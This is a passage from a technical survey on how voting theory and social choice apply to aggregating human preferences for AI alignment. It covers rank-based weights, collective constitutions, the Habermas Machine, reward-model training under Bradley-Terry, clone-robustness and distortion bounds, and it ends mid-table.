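For three values, this gives first place a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.611, second place 0.278 and third place 0.111. These are the average weights across all the sets that fit the ranking, if every such set is equally likely. These sets form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the formula gives its centre.

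*Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) also gives an alternative formula, rank reciprocal weights, which are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Borda points can also serve as weights if we divide them by their total. The table applies all three formulas to the five citizens' rankings and averages the results.

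| Formula | Weights for first, second and third place | Safety | Freedom | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda points | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.411 | 0.411 | 0.178 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 0.400 | 0.382 | 0.218 |

Freedom wins with Borda points, safety wins with rank reciprocal weights, and the two tie with the centroid. In this town, safety wins only if the assumed gap between first and second place is more than twice the gap between second and third, and with the centroid it is exactly twice. The citizens' rankings are the same in all three rows, so the designer's assumption about the strength of their preferences determines the winner.

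The assumption also affects decisions. All three sets of weights give the street cameras a positive score, between 0.04 and 0.09, but the average of the citizens' real weights gives -0.126. The formulas treat the nearly indifferent majority as if they cared much more about safety than about freedom. The centroid is a reasonable guess at a person's weights when we know only their ranking, but averaging it over a population makes sense only if people's real weights are spread out roughly as the formula assumes.

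### A constitution from public votes

AI developers have used rankings and votes to consult the public, though they have mostly asked about rules and responses for chatbots rather than values. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 adults voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

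The researchers chose among the statements using group-aware consensus. Software found two opinion groups among the participants, based on how they voted. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3% of each group, even if one group was much smaller.

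This protects minorities better than a simple majority does, but the score depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 85% of each group supports scores 0.7225 with two groups, just below the cut-off, and 0.61 with three. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, rather than basing it on a principle about how much support is enough.

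The rule is also better at finding agreement than at setting priorities. If the town's majority and minority were the two opinion groups, "put safety before freedom" would score 1 × 0 = 0, and so would "put freedom before safety". The constitution would leave out both statements, so it wouldn't help when the two values conflict.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The constitutions overlapped by about half, and the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The two models performed equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. But its answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give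 an opinion. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

### The Habermas Machine's simulated elections

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used rankings to help small groups agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Their system, the Habermas Machine, works as follows:

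1. Each participant writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the winner.
5. They write critiques of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

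The voting rule must handle nearly identical drafts, which Borda's rule can't do. Suppose the town splits safety into road safety and safety from crime, and everyone ranks the two next to each other, with road safety higher. Under Borda's rule, road safety now gets 11 points and freedom gets 9, so road safety comes first only because safety is on the list twice. The Habermas Machine therefore uses a rule whose result doesn't change when near-copies are added. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of the Schulze method, which starts from majority comparisons and, when they form a cycle, gives priority to the larger majorities.

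According to the same article, the system combines rankings instead of adding up strengths of preference because adding them up assumes that one person's strength is comparable with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings remove the benefit of exaggerating strength, although people can still gain by misreporting their order, as the Borda example shows. Using predicted rankings creates a different risk: if the model predicts wrongly for people who write in non-standard English, for example, they lose influence over which statements the group sees.

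The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, participants compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, who had a financial incentive to write the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the system's statement 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Groups were also less divided after deliberating through the system, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement.

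### OpenAI's collective alignment work

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. To compare their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

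OpenAI turned the rankings into policy without using a voting rule. Researchers and AI models looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

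Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released data from the project in a January follow-up, *CoVal*. Participants had also rated criteria for a good response on a scale from -10 to 10, and written their own. The data cover 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, so researchers can see why people preferred a response as well as which one they preferred. In the fuller of two scoring methods, each criterion that a response meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rate at 6 on average therefore contributes 12, while one that a single person wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10.

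To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then averaged the positions people gave each response to make a single ranking for each prompt, which amounts to Borda's rule. The scores predicted this combined ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, matching its order for about 75% of pairs.

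### Which options should a group accept?

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), combines rankings with approvals. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they find acceptable. The aim is to identify which options the group should consent to, leaving the choice among them to a later decision. The paper gives three reasons to block an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

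The paper's minority protection is based on the idea that a group's power to block an option should match its size. Suppose the town can either install street cameras or do nothing. Everyone accepts doing nothing, but only the three majority citizens accept cameras. The other two are 40% of the town, so they can block cameras if they both reject them and both prefer more than 60% of the options to cameras. They prefer only one of the two options to cameras, or 50%, so they can't block them.

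The version that Dong and colleagues favour compares a group's size with the number of people who accept the option. Two opponents against three supporters count as two-thirds, so the opponents can block the cameras because they prefer more than a third of the options to them. That leaves doing nothing, the same result as averaging the value weights, although nobody had to report a weight. Under this version, an option that fewer than half the people accept can never pass.

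Dong and colleagues tested their rules on existing data, including 319 cases from CoVal in which people ranked four responses and could mark some as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority threshold let through at least one response that a minority should have been able to block. In 52, the basic minority protection rule let through a response that fewer than half the people accepted. The favoured version avoided both problems, as the proofs guarantee. These results assume that people answer honestly, but people can help block an option only by calling it unacceptable, so they have a reason to reject options they could accept.

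## Merging pairwise comparisons, including those used to train language models

If full rankings are too demanding, a town can ask its citizens to compare two values at a time. Comparing every pair takes three questions for three values, 45 for ten, and 171 for Schwartz's nineteen. Lera-Leri and colleagues store each person's answers in a matrix with a row and a column for every value. The entry in row j and column k is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the person prefers value j to value k. Yes-or-no answers become ones and zeros, and an entry can stay blank if the person never compared the two values. This format is more general than a ranking because it can also represent a partial order or a cycle.

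One way to convert a grade into weights is to treat it as a ratio. A grade of 0.75 for safety over freedom leaves 0.25 for freedom, so safety counts three times as much. This assumes that the grade measures how much more safety matters, but someone who answers 0.75 may only mean that they are fairly sure it matters more.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks for the ratios directly. People say how many times more important one value is than another, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a citizen says that safety is 3 times as important as freedom and 5 times as important as fairness, and that freedom is twice as important as fairness. Each answer also determines the reverse comparison, so freedom is 1/3 as important as safety. To get the weights, we multiply the entries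 in each row, take the cube root because there are three values, and divide by the total:

| | Safety | Freedom | Fairness | Cube root of product | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Freedom | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three values.

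The citizen's answers don't quite fit together. If safety is 3 times as important as freedom, and freedom is twice as important as fairness, then safety should be 6 times as important as fairness, not 5. The process measures such discrepancies as follows:

1. Multiply each entry in a row by the weight of its column's value, and add up the results. For safety, this is 1 × 0.65 + 3 × 0.23 + 5 × 0.12, or about 1.95.
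2. Divide by the row's own weight. With perfectly consistent answers the result would be 3, the number of values. Here it is 3.004.
3. Subtract the number of values and divide by that number minus one, which gives a consistency index of about 0.002.
4. Divide by the average index of randomly filled matrices, which is about 0.58 for three values. The resulting consistency ratio is 0.003, far below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1.

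If the citizen had instead called fairness twice as important as safety, the three answers would form a cycle and the ratio would be 0.63. The formula would still return weights of 0.38 for safety, 0.29 for freedom and 0.33 for fairness, so nobody should use the weights without the check.

People whose priorities make sense can also fail the check. Someone who thinks safety is 5 times as important as freedom, and freedom 5 times as important as fairness, should answer 25 for safety over fairness, but the scale stops at 9. Answering 9 gives a ratio of 0.101, just over the limit. Passing the check shows only that the answers agree with each other. The weights may still not reflect the range of the available options, as weights from this process tend not to.

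Groups that use the process often merge their matrices by taking the geometric mean of each entry. An ordinary average can make each of two values more important than the other. For example, if one person answers 3 and another answers 1/3, the average is 1.67 in both directions. If the town's five citizens gave the exact ratios between their weights, ignoring the limit of 9, the merged weights would be 0.19 for safety, 0.55 for freedom and 0.26 for fairness. The ordinary average of their weights is similar, at 0.24, 0.52 and 0.24.

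### Majorities at p = 1, vote shares at p = 2

ℓp aggregation also works on comparison matrices. It merges each entry separately, so the consensus entry is the median at p = 1 and the mean at p = 2. The table shows the results for the town, first with yes-or-no answers and then with grades that match the ratios between each citizen's weights.

| | Yes/no, p = 1 | Yes/no, p = 2 | Graded, p = 1 | Graded, p = 2 |
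| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety over freedom | 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Safety over fairness | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Freedom over fairness | 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

With yes-or-no answers, the median is whatever most people said, so p = 1 returns the majority relation, which can contain cycles. If three people hold the three orders that produce a majority cycle, the p = 1 consensus has a 1 for safety over freedom, for freedom over fairness and for fairness over safety. The distance formula does not require the entries to be consistent with one another. A designer can add that requirement by allowing only matrices that represent a ranking, which turns the method into Kemeny's rule.

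At p = 2, each consensus entry is the share of people who prefer one value to the other. Averaging each value's shares gives 0.7 for freedom, 0.6 for safety and 0.2 for fairness, which are their Borda scores of 7, 6 and 2 divided by the maximum of 10. Counting each value's wins at p = 1 instead is Copeland's rule, which puts safety first. Averaging people's grades puts freedom first and safety last.

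### How a reward model learns from comparisons

AI developers collect yes-or-no comparisons on a much larger scale, between responses instead of values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on human preferences, the comparisons pass through three steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to give every response a score that predicts these choices.
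3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

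The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. If we write w for e^r, the probability becomes w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). This is the same assumption about ratios under which a grade of 0.75 means "three times as important".

Training adjusts the scores to minimise a loss, which for each comparison is:

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

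The loss is 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's and 2.13 if it is 2 lower, so the total loss is smallest when the scores best predict people's choices.

The model makes sense when annotators are imperfect judges of the same thing. If 60% choose A, then A is probably a little better, and the other 40% made a mistake. But the same split arises when 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. Halpern and colleagues point out that in the second case, training merges conflicting preferences while treating the conflict as noise.

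### Why the scores follow Borda's order

We can work out with a short calculation how training handles disagreement if we know what share of a population prefers each response to every other, all pairs count equally, and the reward model can give any response any score.

For a single pair, raising y's score slightly changes the loss at a rate equal to the predicted share of people who prefer y minus the actual share. At the best scores, these differences must cancel out over all of y's comparisons, or a small change to its score would reduce the loss. So for every response y:

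Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y beats z)

The left-hand side is the total vote share that the model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is y's actual total, which is proportional to its Borda score. If we count a comparison of y with itself as a tie, which adds 0.5 to both sides, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. One response therefore has a higher r than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

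The result is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace its underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on rating tournament players. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF.

Suppose the town's citizens compare three responses to a question about street cameras, which put safety, freedom and fairness first, and each citizen prefers the responses in the order of their own values. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for the freedom response, 1.24 for safety and 0 for fairness. They predict the following shares:

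| | Actual share | Predicted share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom over safety | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Freedom over fairness | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Safety over fairness | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The model gets every individual prediction wrong but each response's average right: 0.7 for freedom, 0.6 for safety and 0.2 for fairness. It also predicts that most citizens prefer the freedom response to the safety one, when most prefer the safety one.

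In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of votes, with colours instead of values, and call the result counterintuitive. They also show that it depends on the third option. If the citizens compare only the safety and freedom responses, safety gets the higher score. Adding the fairness response reverses this, although nobody has changed their mind. Freedom is still a defensible answer for this town, but the reward model cannot determine this.

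The last training step can magnify a small difference in scores. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that without the penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda score. With the penalty, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where a higher β means a weaker penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely, β = 1 gives freedom 51%, safety 38% and fairness 11%. Raising β to 10 gives freedom 95%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the penalty is a poor safeguard because it pulls the result towards a model that reflects nobody's considered preferences.

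### How data preparation chooses the voting rule

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, because they assume the minority's votes are noise. In the town, both of safety's 3 to 2 wins would then count as unanimous. Safety's average win rate rises to 1, freedom's falls to 0.5 and fairness's to 0, so the reward model ranks safety first. This change to the data replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, even though the training method stays the same.

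Even the number of annotators can matter. Suppose a developer draws them at random from a large population that splits in the same way as the town, and keeps only the majority's choice for each pair. The average win rates are then:

| Annotators per pair | Safety | Freedom | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Whole population | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

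In this case, increasing the number of annotators per pair from three to five changes the winner, and therefore which value the model favours. A developer would probably think of adding annotators as quality control.

### Near-duplicate responses

Adding near-copies of an option can change the winner under Borda's rule, which is why the Habermas Machine doesn't use it. Reward models have the same weakness, and language models often give the same answer in many wordings, so one answer may appear far more often in the data than another.

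Suppose the model that wrote the responses in the town's data produced four wordings of the safety response, and people are indifferent between them. The freedom response now gets 40% of the votes in four comparisons and 100% in one, for an average of 0.52. Each safety response gets 50% against the other three wordings and 60% against the remaining two responses, for an average of 0.54, so the extra wordings put safety first.

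In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that when a developer adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score and no other score should change much. They prove that standard training lacks this property and offer a weighted loss that has it. Each response is weighted by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Freedom regains its lead if the four safety responses share the weight that a single one would have.

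To illustrate the problem, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that focused on romance got the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, those that focused on art did. With the weighted loss, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. The researchers say this constructed example doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice.

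The remedy also needs a definition of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues represent each text as a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists, but someone has to choose the representation and the set of possible responses. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" might be close together in some representations, and the weighted loss would then treat those opposite answers as near-copies.

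### Reward models that overrule everyone

The Borda result assumes that every response can have its own score. A real reward model has to score responses that were not in its training data, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. They show that such a model can violate the Pareto condition by scoring one response below another even though everyone prefers the first.

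Part of the explanation appears in a small example from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, which needs only one person. Suppose the features are warmth and detail, and the person gives detail twice the weight of warmth (1 and 0.5). There are three responses:

| | Warmth | Detail | Person's score | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
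| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | -0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | -0.09 |

The person prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose also that the squares of the model's weights must add up to one. The weights with the lowest loss are then about 1.00 for warmth and 0.06 for detail, which rank C below B. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which stands out for its warmth, so a high weight on warmth makes both of these predictions more confident. Getting B and C in the right order would reduce the loss by much less, because the two are so similar.

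The problem can occur even if developers don't impose such a limit. When people disagree, a large gap in scores produces a high loss on the comparisons of everyone who prefers the lower-scoring response, and this keeps the weights small. In Ge and colleagues' example, two groups disagree about almost everything but agree on how to rank one pair of very similar responses, and the best-fitting model reverses their ranking of that pair. The model also violates majority consistency, which requires it to follow the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce that ranking. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the result still holds once it is corrected.

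More flexible models don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto condition can still fail on some datasets when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The proofs don't show how common such datasets are.

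Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. A method that violates unanimity can then give a response a lower score than one that is worse on every principle. That would be a serious fault in a model trained to follow a shared value system.

### Proposed repairs

Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the model to majority choices. This restores majority consistency, but they prove that no rule based only on majority choices can always satisfy the Pareto condition when scores must be weighted sums of features. Their solution fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This satisfies both conditions, but it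 assumes that weighted sums of the same features can reproduce every person's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that it may return nothing when the assumption fails.

Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead. In the example above, A's large difference from the other responses dominated the fit. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, a weighted-sum model satisfies the Pareto condition. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling, but may need to collect new comparisons to cover all directions. The model can still violate majority consistency, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is desirable here. With two groups, majority consistency would require the model to follow one group completely if it had 51% of the votes, and the other group completely if the first group's share fell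 to 49%, when a compromise might be better.

Nasipuri and colleagues allow each response a small correction to its score and look for weights that keep both the corrections and the number of reversed preferences low. When majority choices form a cycle, their method drops some of those choices but never a unanimous preference. They tested it on samples of 500 group elections from the Habermas Machine experiments. In each election, five people had ranked four statements. The table shows the share of preferences that the models' weights reversed.

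| | All | Unanimous | Other majorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry with weighted sums | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The Bradley-Terry figure for unanimous preferences suggests that the failure occurs in real data, though not often. The large difference in the last column is less informative, partly because the new method is designed to follow majorities, whereas Bradley-Terry training depends on vote shares and sometimes overrules a narrow majority even when it works as intended. The researchers also counted reversals among the same preferences they used to fit the weights, but a developer needs good scores for new responses, which have no corrections.

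### Choosing without a single score

Giving each response a single score always puts the responses in order, so it can't represent a majority cycle. When three responses beat each other in a perfect cycle, their Borda scores are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that random variation in training may then determine which one the model favours.

One proposal is to use maximal lotteries, which assign probabilities to the responses instead of choosing a single winner. The margin between two responses is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other response or lottery is at least zero.

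When one response beats every other, as safety does for the five citizens, the maximal lottery always picks it. In a three-way cycle with equal margins, it picks each response with a probability of 1/3. In the seven-person town, safety beats freedom by 3 votes, freedom beats fairness by 3, and fairness beats safety by 1. The lottery then picks safety with a probability of 3/7, freedom with 1/7 and fairness with 3/7. The lottery's average margin against safety is 1/7 × (−3) + 3/7 × 1 = 0, and its average margins against freedom and fairness are also zero.

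Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to language models. A preference model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, rather than scoring each response separately. The language model then trains against versions of itself to produce responses that people prefer to its opponent's. Training ideally ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no other way of responding would beat it more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery if there is no penalty for moving away from the original model. They also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions.

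These advantages have several costs:

- **Random answers.** Two people who ask the same question may get responses based on different priorities. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but a city that needs one set of priorities would have to draw lots.
- **Harder training.** For a short list of responses, a standard optimisation method finds the lottery exactly. A language model has too many possible responses for that, and can only approach the equilibrium by repeatedly competing with itself. Developers also lose the single score that lets them evaluate a response on its own.
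- **Near-duplicates.** Exact copies don't affect the total probability of an answer, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however small the difference.
- **Abrupt changes.** With two responses, a shift from 49% to 51% support moves a response's probability from 0 to 1. In practice developers add a penalty here too, which softens the change but again ties the result to the original model.

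The lottery can also give odd results in a cycle. In the seven-person town, it picks fairness three times as often as freedom, although fairness has the lowest Borda score. And like a reward model trained on yes-or-no choices, it doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

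## What is lost when strength of preference is not recorded

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced distortion, a measure of how much welfare a group can lose when a voting rule uses only rankings. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest total welfare available to the total welfare from the option the rule chooses.

Suppose the town of five citizens has to put one value first, and a citizen's weight on a value is the welfare they get if the town chooses it. The totals are:

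- freedom: 3 × 0.34 + 2 × 0.80 = 2.62
- fairness: 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.20
- safety: 3 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.18

Majority comparison, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule all choose safety, although freedom's total is 2.2 times as high. Safety's total is even slightly lower than that of fairness, which nobody ranks first. Borda's rule chooses freedom, which has the highest total.

### The worst case for the town

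A rule that sees only rankings can't calculate the factor of 2.2, because it depends on the weights. Distortion therefore considers all the weights that are consistent with the rankings, and takes the largest value of:

highest total welfare of any option ÷ total welfare of the chosen option

For the town's rankings, the worst cases are:

- **If the town chooses safety:** the three majority citizens could be indifferent, with weights of 1/3 on everything, while the other two care only about freedom. Freedom would total 3 and safety 1, a factor of 3.
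- **If the town chooses freedom:** the majority could care only about safety while the other two are indifferent. Safety would total 3.67 and freedom 0.67, a factor of 5.5.

A designer who has only the rankings and wants to limit the possible loss should therefore choose safety, even though freedom is much better under the citizens' real weights. A lottery limits the loss further. If the town picks safety with 55% probability and freedom with 45%, the best option's welfare is never more than about 1.6 times the town's expected welfare. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier and colleagues design rules that minimise the worst-case loss in this way.

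### How the loss grows with the number of options

Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey the general results. The main ones assume that each person's welfare numbers add up to one, as value weights do. With m options, they are:

| Rule | Worst-case factor |
| --- | --- |
| Borda | No limit |
| Plurality (most first choices wins) | Grows like m² |
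| Best deterministic rule | Grows like m² |
| Best randomised rule | Grows like √m, or very slightly faster |

Going from 10 options to 40 multiplies m² by 16 but √m only by 2.

The bound for plurality comes from Caragiannis and Procaccia. With n people and m options, the winner is the first choice of at least n/m people. Each of them gets at least 1/m from it, because each person's numbers add up to one and none is larger than the number for their first choice. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m². No option can total more than n, so the factor is at most m².

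To see why other deterministic rules can't do much better, suppose 80 people rank ten options. Eight options are each the first choice of 10 people. The last two, X and Y, are nobody's first choice, but each is the second choice of 40 people, who support four of the eight. Say the rule picks X, or an option whose supporters rank X second. The following weights fit the rankings:

- Ten people who rank X second are indifferent and give every option 0.1. If the rule picked a first-choice option, they are its supporters.
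- The other 30 people who rank X second care only about their first choice.
- The 40 people who rank Y second divide their weight equally between Y and their first choice.

The chosen option then has total welfare of 1, and Y has 21. If the rule picks Y, or an option on Y's side, the same argument works with X and Y swapped. With m options, the factor is m(m − 2)/4 + 1.

Borda's rule can do even worse, choosing an option that gives nobody any welfare. Suppose everyone cares only about their first choice, and half the population ranks four options A, C, D, B while the other half ranks them B, C, D, A. C wins with an average Borda score of 2 points, against 1.5 for A and B, even though it is nobody's first choice.

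By this standard plurality is far better than Borda's rule, yet Borda's rule picks the best value in the town, while plurality picks safety. A worst-case bound limits how badly a rule can fail but is a poor guide to how it performs on ordinary preferences.

The bounds are much lower when people's preferences follow distances. Suppose people and options are points in a space, much as sets of value weights are in ℓp aggregation, and each person's loss is their distance from the chosen option. Rankings alone are then enough to find an option whose total loss is at most three times the lowest possible, however many options there are. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a factor below three, and Copeland's rule guarantees a factor of five. But this assumption excludes some plausible preferences. For example, if one person is close to both X and Y, and another is close to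 X, the second person can't be far from Y.

### Asking a few numerical questions

In the town, it would be enough to ask each of the five citizens one question: how much weight they put on their top value. Safety would then get 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 and freedom would get 2 × 0.80 = 1.60, so freedom would win.

In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), Amanatidis and colleagues study how far such questions reduce distortion when a rule already has everyone's rankings. They prove that a number of questions per person that grows like log² m can keep the distortion below a constant, however many options there are. A simple procedure shows where the log² comes from:

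1. Ask each person how much welfare their top option gives them.
2. Find the place in their ranking where options become worth less than half as much as the top one. Asking about the middle of the list, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, takes about log₂ m questions.
3. Do the same for a quarter, an eighth and so on down to 1/m, which takes about log₂ m searches.
4. Round each option's value down to the nearest of these levels, or to zero if it is below the last one, and choose the option with the highest total.

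Rounding loses at most half of any value above the last level, and values below that level are too small to add much. The chosen option therefore has at least a third of the best possible total.

For 1,000 options, this method takes about 100 questions per person instead of 1,000. For Schwartz's nineteen values it would take about 25, more than the 19 needed to ask for each weight directly. The method could help a city with hundreds of budget proposals, but a designer with a short list of values might as well ask for every weight. The proofs also assume that people answer accurately, but in practice the numbers they give depend on the scale and the question.

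### What noisy answers reveal

All these bounds assume that people always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference. If people who are nearly indifferent answer almost at random, a large set of comparisons contains information about how strong preferences are.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to study how language models learn from human comparisons. In their analysis, each person has a welfare number between 0 and 1 for every response, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to each person separately:

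P(person i chooses x over y) = σ(β · (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

Here β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, not the strength of the training penalty. If someone would choose the worst possible response over the best possible response in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

If we use that β and treat the value weights as the welfare numbers, a citizen who prefers safety to freedom by 0.02 chooses safety 52% of the time, and one who prefers freedom by 0.75 chooses freedom 97% of the time. In a large population that splits the same way as the town, freedom gets 67% of the votes against safety. Majority comparison now gives the right result, though it gave the wrong one when everyone answered consistently. Safety would regain its majority only if β rose above about 80.

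The votes still don't reveal total welfare exactly, because the probability that a person votes for the option they prefer levels off as the preference gets stronger. At β = 4.6, doubling a gap in welfare from 0.5 to 1 raises that probability only from 91% to 99%. Suppose 2.3% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 97.7% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. Every comparison splits 50–50, so no rule based on these votes can distinguish A from the other options, even though A's average welfare is 2.34 times as high as theirs.

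Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This guarantee is 2.34 for β = 4.6. It falls towards 1 as people's answers become noisier and grows without limit as they become more consistent. However, noise improves the guarantee only when data are plentiful, because a developer needs more comparisons to detect the same difference in welfare when answers are noisier.

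Noise also reverses the ranking of voting rules. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) assumes that people rank all the options with this kind of noise. It proves that the distortion of Borda's and Copeland's rules is at most twice the formula above, or about 4.7 for β = 4.6, regardless of the number of options. With 100 options, plurality's distortion is at least about 48, because plurality uses only first choices, so similar options split the vote and most of the information about strength is lost.

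### Reward-based training and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues find that standard reward-model training and Nash learning from human feedback have different guarantees, even though both use the same comparisons. The table gives the distortion for β = 4.6 with unlimited data.

| Method | Model can change freely | Model must stay close to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
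| Reward-based training | Above 2.34, at most 5.50 | No comparable guarantee |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee in both columns. When the model must stay close to the original, the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with β. It can even have no limit if the developer pairs some responses with each other unusually often.

We can see what goes wrong with three responses and a population in which 4% of people have unusual preferences:

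| Response | Welfare for 96% | Welfare for 4% | Average welfare | Votes against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
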